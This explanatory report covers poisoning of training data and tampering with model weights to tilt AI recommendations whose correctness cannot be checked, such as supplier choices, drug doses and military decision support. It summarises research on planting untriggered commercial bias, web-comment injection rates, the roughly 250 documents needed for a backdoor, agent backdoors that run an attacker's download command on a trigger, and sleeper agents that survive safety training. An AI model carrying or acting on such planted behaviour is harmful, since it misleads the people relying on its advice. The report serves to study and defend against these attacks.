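# Corrupted training data and tampered models as a risk to AI recommendations that cannot be checked against a known answer

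## What can be corrupted, and what it means to have no known answer

Data poisoning and model tampering change how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves by interfering with how it is made. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data, the examples from which the model learns. In model tampering, someone directly changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or the code that produces them. The result of either is called corruption. The term excludes accidental mistakes in data, though these can also do harm.

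A tester can catch a corrupted model by comparing its outputs with reference answers, which are answers known to be correct, and counting the errors. Often no such answers exist. Doctors, buyers and military staffs ask AI systems about a dose, a supplier or a course of action because they do not already know which is best, and a slight bias in the advice then produces no plainly wrong answer.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a purchasing office has an AI system recommend supplier A or supplier B for each of many orders. The two are about equally good. A is a little cheaper on some orders and B is a little faster on others, so an honest adviser would recommend each about half the time. An attacker who profits from A's sales wants the system to recommend A slightly more often, say 55 times in 100 instead of 50. The system can do this without making an absurd recommendation,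 because an honest adviser could also have recommended A for any one of those orders, and the system can give true reasons for it.

### From training data to a recommendation

Systems that give advice in prose are mostly large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of general text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Somebody then builds the model into a product, where it receives the user's question along with instructions and perhaps some documents. The model uses its weights and that text to compute a probability for each possible continuation, such as "Choose supplier A", and the product uses those probabilities to select the words of the answer.

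An attacker can change the weights before the product exists, or the text while people are using it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also divides attacks into a training stage and a deployment stage. It uses "poisoning" only for the training stage and classifies attackers by what they control, such as part of the training data or the model's parameters. Its term "model poisoning" means roughly what this report calls model tampering.

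In the purchasing office's case, someone could poison the training data by publishing slanted comparisons of A and B online for developers to collect, or tamper with the model by editing a downloaded copy's weights before the office installs it.

### Backdoors and untriggered bias

The behaviour an attacker plants is separate from how the attacker gains access. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. For example, the system picks A whenever an order carries a certain project name and otherwise shows no preference. In image recognition, the trigger might be a square of white pixels, an example given by Vassilev and colleagues. Untriggered bias is a planted tilt that needs no cue and affects all answers on a subject, so that A does a little better in every comparison with B.

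Researchers have planted bias that needs no trigger in order to study it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of competing products, including Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The researchers randomly picked which product in each pair to favour. For each pair, another model, GPT-4o, wrote 50 questions, each with one reply that suited the attacker and one that did not. The researchers used 40 of these questions and their replies to poison the pretraining data and kept the other ten for the test. They counted the attack as a success when the trained model gave the attacker's reply the higher probability.

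The same experiment included 50 pairs in which one item was factually correct, and the poisoned data always favoured the wrong one. Anyone with an encyclopedia can check a model's answers on those pairs. The choice between Boeing and Airbus has no known correct answer, so the researchers could measure the model's bias only against the direction they had chosen, which a buyer of the model would not know.

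*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a tidier measurement, comparing completions that are identical except that the two company names are swapped. This keeps a model's general tendency to favour a certain phrasing from being mistaken for a tendency to favour one company. The researchers averaged the outcome over 20 held-out pairs, on a scale from 0% (against the attacker's choice every time) to 100% (for it every time). A score away from 50% does not by itself prove corruption, since an untouched model may already favour the better-known name, so the score needs to be compared with that of a similar model believed to be uncorrupted. Both experiments also measured the probability of ready-made sentences, not the recommendation that a user would receive.

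*Layer of Truth* (2025) distinguishes targeted misinformation from random errors in training data. Random errors point in many directions, while targeted misinformation repeats one plausible but wrong association, which training a model to predict the next word may amplify. The paper compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after hearing it several times.

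### Text that the model reads at the time of use

A model with sound weights can still give slanted advice if someone tampers with its input. Many products fetch web pages or company documents to help answer a question, keep notes from earlier conversations, or add standing instructions before the user's message. An attacker who alters any of these can change the recommendation without touching the training.

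In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in a database of some 42 million items describing a company's software, then had nine commercial models query it. When the question pointed directly at the planted material, the models accepted the false security claims in all 269 valid trials, out of 270 run. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. The models' inferences from the false entries were sound, and their weights had not changed.

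That last fact is why such attacks are not the subject here. Once someone corrects the database, the model gives the same advice it gave before the attack. Corrupted weights, by contrast, carry over into every product built on the model, and clean documents do not repair them. The purchasing office may have trouble telling which problem it has, since both can produce the same run of orders for A.

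### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the problem of having no known answer long before language models existed, and they call it the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever tells a tester whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on DevelopSense, a software tester's site, Howden said an oracle could be as simple as a table, values worked out by hand or an informal description of what the program should do.

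Barr and colleagues formally define a test oracle D as a function that takes a test *a*, meaning an input and the behaviour that followed, and returns true or false. D may be partial, giving no verdict on some tests. They also define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict. D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so that whatever D accepts is correct, and complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so that D accepts everything that is correct. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle accepts output *o* for input *i* if *o* = *i*². No such formula exists for "A or B?", and Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know G outside the most trivial cases.

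Research on software testing has mostly dealt with cases where something can substitute for a known answer. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Of these, 317 took their oracle from a formal specification, and 245 derived one from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle. Some derived oracles are partial and rely on known relations between outputs. These are the forerunners of the consistency check, which tests whether several answers can all be right together.

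When every technique for checking a program's output fails, the last resort is a person with a fair idea of what to expect. This works for a payroll program but works badly for advice, because the person who could judge the recommendation is often the one who asked for it.

Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, observes that in machine learning the data is the oracle. Developers usually split a dataset in two, train the model on one part and score it on the other. If an attacker poisoned the whole dataset before the split, the test data has the same bias as the model, and a model that favours A will score well for doing so.

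### Three reasons why an answer can be missing

Sometimes the answer becomes known only after the decision has been made, as with a forecast of whether a war will break out or a price will rise. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin as an example. Enough tosses will establish that the coin is fair, but the next toss remains just as uncertain. Similarly, if a system gives a 90% chance of an uprising and none follows, the forecast may still have been a good one. Checking a system's forecasts therefore requires comparing many of them with outcomes. Weather forecasters can do this, but recorded uprisings number in the hundreds at most. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, finds that both accurate models and directly observed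 data are lacking for predictions about how people will act.

In other cases nobody ever observes the answer, because the decision changes what happens. A judge who follows advice to detain a defendant will never learn whether that person would have returned to court, so court records contain this outcome only for defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a trial can compare the average results of two drugs, but it cannot show how a particular patient who received one drug would have responded to the other.

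There are also questions with no single agreed answer, even when all the facts are known. For example, people choosing between a cheap supplier and a dependable one may weigh price and reliability differently. Seca gives an example from image recognition, in which a model must name the main object in a picture of a bucket of oranges. Both "bucket" and "oranges" are defensible labels, so a test set that accepts only one arbitrarily excludes the other. Barr and colleagues allow for such cases in their theory, in which correctness can be a subjective human judgement.

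These reasons can apply to the same decision. If the purchasing office gives an order to A, it learns within a few months how A performed, but it never learns how B would have performed. Even if it could see both results, its accountant and its production manager might still disagree about which was better.

### Military decision support

Armed forces already use systems that give this kind of advice. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe an AI decision-support system as software that combines many kinds of data into a shared store of knowledge, tailors information to each user and automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps using Maven in 2022 needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users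 by 2025, and every US combatant command held licences by early 2026.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a scenario in which a system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets for an analyst. Each target is listed with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. When asked for options, the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. The target then prepares to move, and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, so officers must weigh the target's escape against more civilian deaths. No reference answer exists for that decision, and a strike removes any chance of seeing what the target would have done next.

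Supply work is closer to what a purchasing office does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system, not yet built, to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. It would forecast demand, track stocks, keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. The plan would set which depot supplies which unit and by what road, and several different plans might work about equally well.

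Users can't simply check the system's recommendations, partly because they adopted it for speed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system also shapes the decision before a human is involved, since an officer who reviews a ranked list tends to review the top of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that staff may check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", and that tools to detect AI failures automatically are generally still missing. The confidence figures on the screen are a weak substitute for checking, because image classifiers can report a wrong identification with high confidence. Users also can't rely much on past validation. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few battle models, other than those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

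Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, however, that a staff that gets its plan in minutes could use the saved hours to review it and try alternatives more than current practice allows. Whether it does depends on its commanders, and both writers expect pressure to cut people and time.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways include deliberate corruption in their list of dangers. They distinguish poisoned training data, which can teach a model subtly wrong behaviour, from false sensor readings fed in during operations. They also list the "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that behaves normally in testing but might direct fire at allied forces when triggered. Their evidence comes from experiments with frontier models. They call an effect on real operations plausible, but cite no fielded military system that an adversary has corrupted in this way.

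## How tampered data and altered weights get into a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and most stages use material that outsiders made, including web text for pretraining, and contractors' examples and human reviewers' ratings for fine-tuning. Many organisations instead download a finished model. An attacker can try to tamper with any of these data sources or with the finished model, but they require different kinds of access, and corruption introduced early may not survive the developer's later changes.

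### Public comments in a web crawl

Web text is the easiest material to tamper with, since anyone can publish some. Getting it into a model is harder. Developers collect pages with a crawler, a program that fetches and saves them, and then discard most of the result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would remain. Their attacker owns no website and only adds comments to other people's pages. For a comment to reach the training data, the page must take comments, the comment must survive the conversion of the page into plain text, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. The estimate multiplies the three probabilities:

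P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. They then ran a standard tool that extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of their comments remained in the extracted text.

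The third factor comes from the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Simple rules about features such as length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving about 5.5% of the original pages. The filters kept only 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

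The first factor is the least certain, because it counts pages where the researchers detected comments, and many sites accept comments only from registered users. A separate count in the paper's appendix lists 84,429 open forms against 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%. Applying that share would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. This correction is rough, because the appendix's totals don't match the smaller sample behind the main figure, and an attacker could register. Graf and colleagues also warn that some sites may block spam in ways a saved page doesn't show, and that another developer's filters could give a different result. They posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming anyone.

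The 0.13% is the success rate for each page tried. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, or about 820,000 at the lower rate. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of crawled documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to do better in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text.

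Advertisements, another possible route into training data, turned out not to work. A buyer of ad space can reach many sites without their owners' direct approval, because an outside network picks each programmatic ad when a visitor opens a page. But a crawler that saves the page without running its code gets only an empty slot. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisement in any of them. They then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the code as a browser would. Most of the slots filled, but about three-quarters held a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. The little readable text was Google's suggested links or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The researchers left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves.

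Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages that had passed the filters. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Those claims survive more often because they are part of a passage's meaning, which a good rewrite keeps. So this step works well against crude backdoors but poorly against the kind of slant that would help supplier A.

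### Shared datasets

Developers also reuse datasets that other people assembled. Some of these are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, whoever buys it next controls what later users download. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this, and they also studied edits to Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites their estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

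An attacker needs only to buy a web address or edit an encyclopedia. Wikipedia's volunteers may reverse a false edit within the hour, but any copy made in the meantime will still contain it. Later filters are unlikely to catch a well-written false sentence copied from Wikipedia, because developers often train their quality classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia.

### Contractors and raters

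To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs access to the supply chain, such as through a job with a contractor that writes sample answers. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

Souly and colleagues report that in 2023, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned training examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the model advising the purchasing office were similarly poisoned to rate supplier B slightly lower because of its name, the office would have trouble noticing.

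Fine-tuning often later uses human preference ratings. A reviewer sees two answers to a question and marks the better one. The developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these marks, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Or it can train the main model directly on the marked pairs. Researchers have planted backdoors through both methods. The attacker must be one of the reviewers or change their marks before the developer uses them.

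A developer could catch careless or dishonest reviewers by including some questions with reference answers, but a reviewer who marks those correctly and prefers A on questions without a known answer would pass. Ratings also come late in training, so few later steps could remove the corruption.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers mostly described poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same share means more poisoned documents, and poisoning should get harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share.

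The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to create a backdoor that would make the model write nonsense after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

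To measure this, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 was enough to make the text visibly nonsensical. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack was no weaker when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

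In two follow-up experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution of poisoned examples in larger datasets.

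The finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor may not apply to short comments. Graf and colleagues combine that number with the comment estimate to conclude that comments on 190,000 pages would be enough. But the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a 37-word comment has perhaps 50, so 250 comments would hold about a thirtieth of the text. Neither team tested whether short comments teach a model as much as long documents do. Graf and colleagues' own training experiment, on preferences between companies, fixed the share of poisoned tokens rather than the number of comments.

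#### The scaling theory

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, approached the matter from another side and asked how much poison harms a model's ordinary performance. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at different poison rates and tested them on clean text. Here perplexity shows how badly a model predicts that text, so lower is better. Writing ε for the poison rate by tokens, they defined the damage as

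Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean baseline) − 1

and found that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a. The exponent *a* determines how fast the damage fades as poison gets rarer. Suppose a developer removes 99% of the poison. If *a* is 1, the damage drops to a hundredth. If *a* is 2, it drops to a ten-thousandth, and if *a* is ½, only to a tenth.

The simplest theory predicts that the exponent *a* is 2. Training on clean data brings the weights to a point where the error is lowest, like the bottom of a bowl. A little poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near that point, the error grows with the square of the distance, so the damage grows with ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any similarly smooth theory gives whole-number exponents, but the exponents in their trained models were fractional and varied with model size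 and time in training.

They attribute the fractions to rare examples. In their simplified model, the learner caps the influence of any single example. A high cap lets it learn more from rare clean examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence, and the best compromise yields a fractional exponent. Its value depends on how much clean data there is. In one setting of the model, the exponent *a* is 1 when every feature has many clean examples to dilute the poison, and ½ when a feature has so few that one poisoned example can outweigh them.

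Halder and colleagues measured general damage rather than whether a trigger works, so they didn't directly test the near-constant number. Both findings can be true, since a few hundred documents might be plenty for a backdoor but far too small a share to spoil the model's other writing. They also used higher poison rates than attack studies usually do, and they say the link from their simplified model to real language models depends on assumptions that nobody has yet established.

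Still, the case of scarce clean data suggests why a trigger might need so few examples. A made-up trigger phrase doesn't appear in the clean text, so adding more clean text does nothing to contradict the poison. An untriggered preference for supplier A over supplier B would have to compete with what the web already contains about both, and a bigger crawl brings in more of that text. If this reasoning holds, the number of documents needed to plant such a preference would grow with the dataset, and an obscure supplier would be easier to promote than a famous one. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviour with a trigger, so their result can't confirm or rule out either prediction.

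#### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the near-constant number more stringently in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by also putting their poisoned models through the later stages of training. They studied agents, which are models that act by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's address.

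The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data, first on sample answers, then on preference pairs, and finally on practice tasks that a program could score. In the test, each model answered every prompt 32 times, and the attack counted as a success if any of the 32 answers contained a dangerous command.

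One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's request. It worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. All three were trained on the same poisoned documents, so here too larger models were no harder to attack, and in this case they were easier. The other trigger, an odd string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even for the largest model.

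The figures above come from poisoned documents that stated the rule as a plain fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations that demonstrated the rule, the file path worked on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than a learned belief.

They then lowered the poison rate for the largest model, using the odd string. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 20.0% comes from one training run, while the 10.5% above is an average over three. The lower rates also had one run each, so the small rise at the lowest rate is probably noise.

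Even at their lowest poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The token counts were closer, at about 500,000 for Hu and 420,000 for Souly. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore produced a very weak backdoor in Hu's study and a dependable one in Souly's. Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour and measured it after the model's full training, and either difference could explain the weaker result. They did not test the low rates with the file path, which had worked much better.

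On this evidence, the near-constant number holds for simple, triggered behaviour measured during training or straight after it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors would last through later training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. A backdoor that works on 1.4% of prompts may be enough to break into one computer, but tilting the purchasing office's orders towards A requires an effect that recurs. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they say it is an open question whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

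### Downloaded weights

The routes described so far all leave poisoned data somewhere, even if nobody finds it, but tampering with the model itself may leave none. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download them, change them and offer the changed version to others. An attacker can do this without access to the original developer, but the victim has to choose the altered copy. Alternatively, the attacker can break into the computer where the victim keeps a sound copy and alter it there.

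An attacker can change a model's weights by fine-tuning them on slanted examples, which he keeps to himself, or by editing some of the numbers directly. Either way, a purchasing office that installs the model receives a large file of numbers. The original training data may be clean, so checking it won't reveal the change. If the office meant to install an exact copy of a published model, it can compare the two files and see that they differ. But offices often choose a version that somebody adapted for purchasing work. That version is supposed to differ from the published model, so a difference between the files isn't evidence of tampering.

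Fine-tuning the model again on the office's own clean data may not remove any corruption. In 2024 experiments, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived later safety training on clean data. Souly and colleagues note that larger models in those experiments were more likely to keep them.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists model-sharing sites among the places where attackers could act. One altered model on such a site could end up in many products, whose makers may all believe someone else has checked the model.

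### Insiders

An employee of the developer may be able to reach the data, the training code and the weights. This access is the hardest for an outsider to get and the most useful. An insider could alter the code to add slanted examples during training, while the stored dataset that reviewers would later inspect stays clean. An insider could also change the weights after the final tests, when no further training will undo the change. The remaining protection then is other people, such as colleagues who must approve changes or who compare the released file with the tested one.

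Hershkovitz names insiders as possible attackers, alongside states, criminals and corporate competitors, and lists data labelling among their targets. A data labeller has much less access than an engineer but may face less scrutiny.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats. They then have the teacher generate unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may name the cat as its favourite animal and even make cat jokes.

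Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They also showed it in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

This matters because developers often train one model on the output of another. Suppose a contractor generates practice material for the purchasing office's system with a model that favours supplier A. The material might concern arithmetic or office correspondence and never name a supplier, so neither searching for A's name nor reading every line would reveal the preference. It is a guess whether a commercial preference would pass between models as a fondness for cats did, and an attacker would struggle to rely on an effect that occurs only sometimes.

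The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights face less risk from it. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works. This lack of detail also makes the explanation hard to check on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect to be reliable.

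### Cases outside the laboratory

People were manipulating shared sources of information long before language models learned from them. Hershkovitz mentions ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and networks of web pages built to push a site up the search rankings. He offers four cases of data poisoning itself, which differ considerably in what they can prove.

Two of the three cases are closer to research than to attacks by an enemy. One concerns Wikipedia and LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and appears to be the work of Carlini and colleagues on what an attacker could do. The other is a 2018 study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors must adjust to the patient. Researchers made small, targeted changes to the data, which misdirected models that recommend a dose. This is close to the worry about advice that cannot be checked against a known answer. The third case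 happened in public. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users quickly changed its behavior in ways that were obvious without a subtle test.

The fourth case, the Pravda network, is the most relevant to slanted advice. Hershkovitz describes it as a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. He writes that the content may then enter the training data of language models, or a system may retrieve it while answering a question. He does not attribute the effect to either route alone.

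A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims could have found it through web search or learned it in training. If it repeats the claim only when it can search the web, and links to the network's pages, it probably retrieved the claim. If it still repeats the claim with search switched off, the claim is probably in the weights. The model may still have learned it from another source that contained the same claim, and testing this would require a comparison with a model trained without the network's pages.

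## How corruption tilts a recommendation

A recommendation can be a number, such as a dose, or a choice between named options, such as suppliers. Corruption can shift a number by any amount, but it changes a choice only if it moves a different option into first place. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to tilt.

### A dose from a fitted line

A regression model is a formula, fitted to past records, that predicts one number from others. In the simplest kind the formula is a straight line, dose = w·x + b, where x is some measurement of the patient. The method of least squares picks the slope w and the starting height b that make this quantity, the mean squared error, as small as possible:

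(1/n) × Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of records, xᵢ is the measurement of patient i, and yᵢ is the dose that suited that patient.

Suppose five patients with measurements of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 did well on weekly doses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mg. The line dose = 10x fits them exactly. An attacker adds one false record of a patient with a measurement of 5 who did well on 10 mg. The old line misses that record by 40 mg, which raises the total squared error from 0 to 40² = 1,600. Least squares tilts the line to dose = 5x + 10, which lowers the total to 1,000. The model now recommends 35 mg instead of 50 for a patient with a measurement of 5, and 15 mg instead of 10 for a patient with a measurement of 1. It still recommends 20 mg at a measurement of 2, so a doctor who tried only that case would not notice the change.

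One false record in six is a high proportion. With 20 genuine patients at each measurement and two copies of the same false record, about 2% of the total, the line becomes roughly dose = 9.25x + 1.5. The highest dose falls from 50 mg to 47.7 mg and the lowest rises from 10 mg to 10.8 mg. If the false records instead occur in the same proportion at every measurement, they shift the whole line in one direction. For example, if 2% of the records at each measurement show half the proper dose, every recommendation drops by 1%.

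### The warfarin experiments

Warfarin is a natural test case because its safe range is narrow. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned regression models that predict a patient's weekly dose from demographic details, genes and other medicines. To make the predictions as wrong as possible, their program added false records to the training data and repeatedly adjusted them, refitting the model each time.

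When false records made up 20% of the training data, the dose recommended by LASSO, a common form of linear regression that penalises large weights, changed from its level before the attack by at least 93% for three-quarters of patients, at least 139% for half and at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% false records, the dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so changes larger than that must be overdoses, unless the formula produced negative doses. A patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week whose dose rose by 139% would be recommended about 72 mg, which many doctors would question.

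The warfarin attack by Jagielski and colleagues aimed to increase error in general, not for particular patients or in a particular direction, and its poisoning rate of 8% or 20% wasn't small. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 warfarin study, apparently this one, as making small, targeted changes, which doesn't fit the attack. Jagielski and colleagues say the same mathematics would work for an attacker who wanted specific wrong predictions, but they left testing that to future work.

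*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tested an amount of false data that one contributor could plausibly supply. The warfarin dataset has 59 contributors, so each provided 1.7% of it on average. Müller and colleagues added 2% false records, pairing realistic patient details with doses from the opposite end of the allowed range. Across seven kinds of model, the median of the average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by about 21%.

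One of the seven, Huber regression, had its error rise only from 8.40 to 8.46. It counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so a false record far from the line shifts it less. But when Jagielski and colleagues made false records closer to the genuine ones, Huber regression sometimes did worse than having no defence.

Both teams could measure the damage because the dataset records the dose that turned out to suit each patient. But even the clean models missed that dose by about 8.5 mg a week on average. A planted shift of 1 mg would be too small to notice against that error in any single patient, though it would probably show in the average over a thousand patients with known doses.

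### A small share of all text, a large share of one subject

Poisoned data shifts a language model's probabilities much as it tilts a fitted line. With each passage, pretraining adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next a little more probable. Over many passages, the probability of each continuation moves towards how often it follows similar text. The effect of a false claim about supplier A therefore depends mainly on the other text about A and its rivals, and little on unrelated text such as recipes or football reports.

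This is why the overall poison rate can mislead. Let p be the poison as a share of all training text, and g the genuine text on the same subject, also as a share of all training text. The poison's share of what the model reads on that subject is

p ÷ (p + g)

In an invented example, poisoned text about a subject makes up 0.001% of all training text, and clean text about it makes up 0.01%. The poisoned share of text on that subject is then 0.001 ÷ 0.011, or about 9%. With the same amount of poison, the share would be about 1% for a subject ten times as common and 50% for one ten times as rare.

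Suppose genuine comparisons favour A and B equally often and the poison always favours A. A model that reproduced these frequencies would favour A with a probability of 0.91 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1, or about 54.5%. Poisoning one part in 100,000 of the training text would therefore achieve almost the 55 orders in 100 that the attacker targeting the purchasing office wants.

Real models don't copy frequencies this neatly. They also apply what they learned from related subjects. Much of the genuine text about two suppliers never compares them, so poisoned text would make up a larger share of the text that does.

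The effect also depends on how the AI product chooses an answer. Some products draw one at random according to the model's probabilities, so a 54.5% preference for A gives it about 54.5 of every 100 evenly matched orders. Others always output the most probable answer, so A would win all 100.

The same tilt has very little effect when the evidence clearly favors one option. Going from 50% to 54.5% multiplies the odds on A by 1.2. If the same factor applied to an order where B was clearly better and A had a 10% chance, A's chance would rise to about 12%. The tilt would mostly change the outcome of close orders, where nobody can show that the advice was wrong.

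### A planted preference between companies

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures such a tilt in models trained from scratch. Graf and colleagues used three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that all favoured the same company, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for the comparison with swapped company names.

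The researchers trained models of five sizes on web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on sample conversations free of poison, a step called instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the average preference for the favoured company across the three pairs, where 50% means no preference.

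| Parameters | Clean, before tuning | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Clean, after tuning | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
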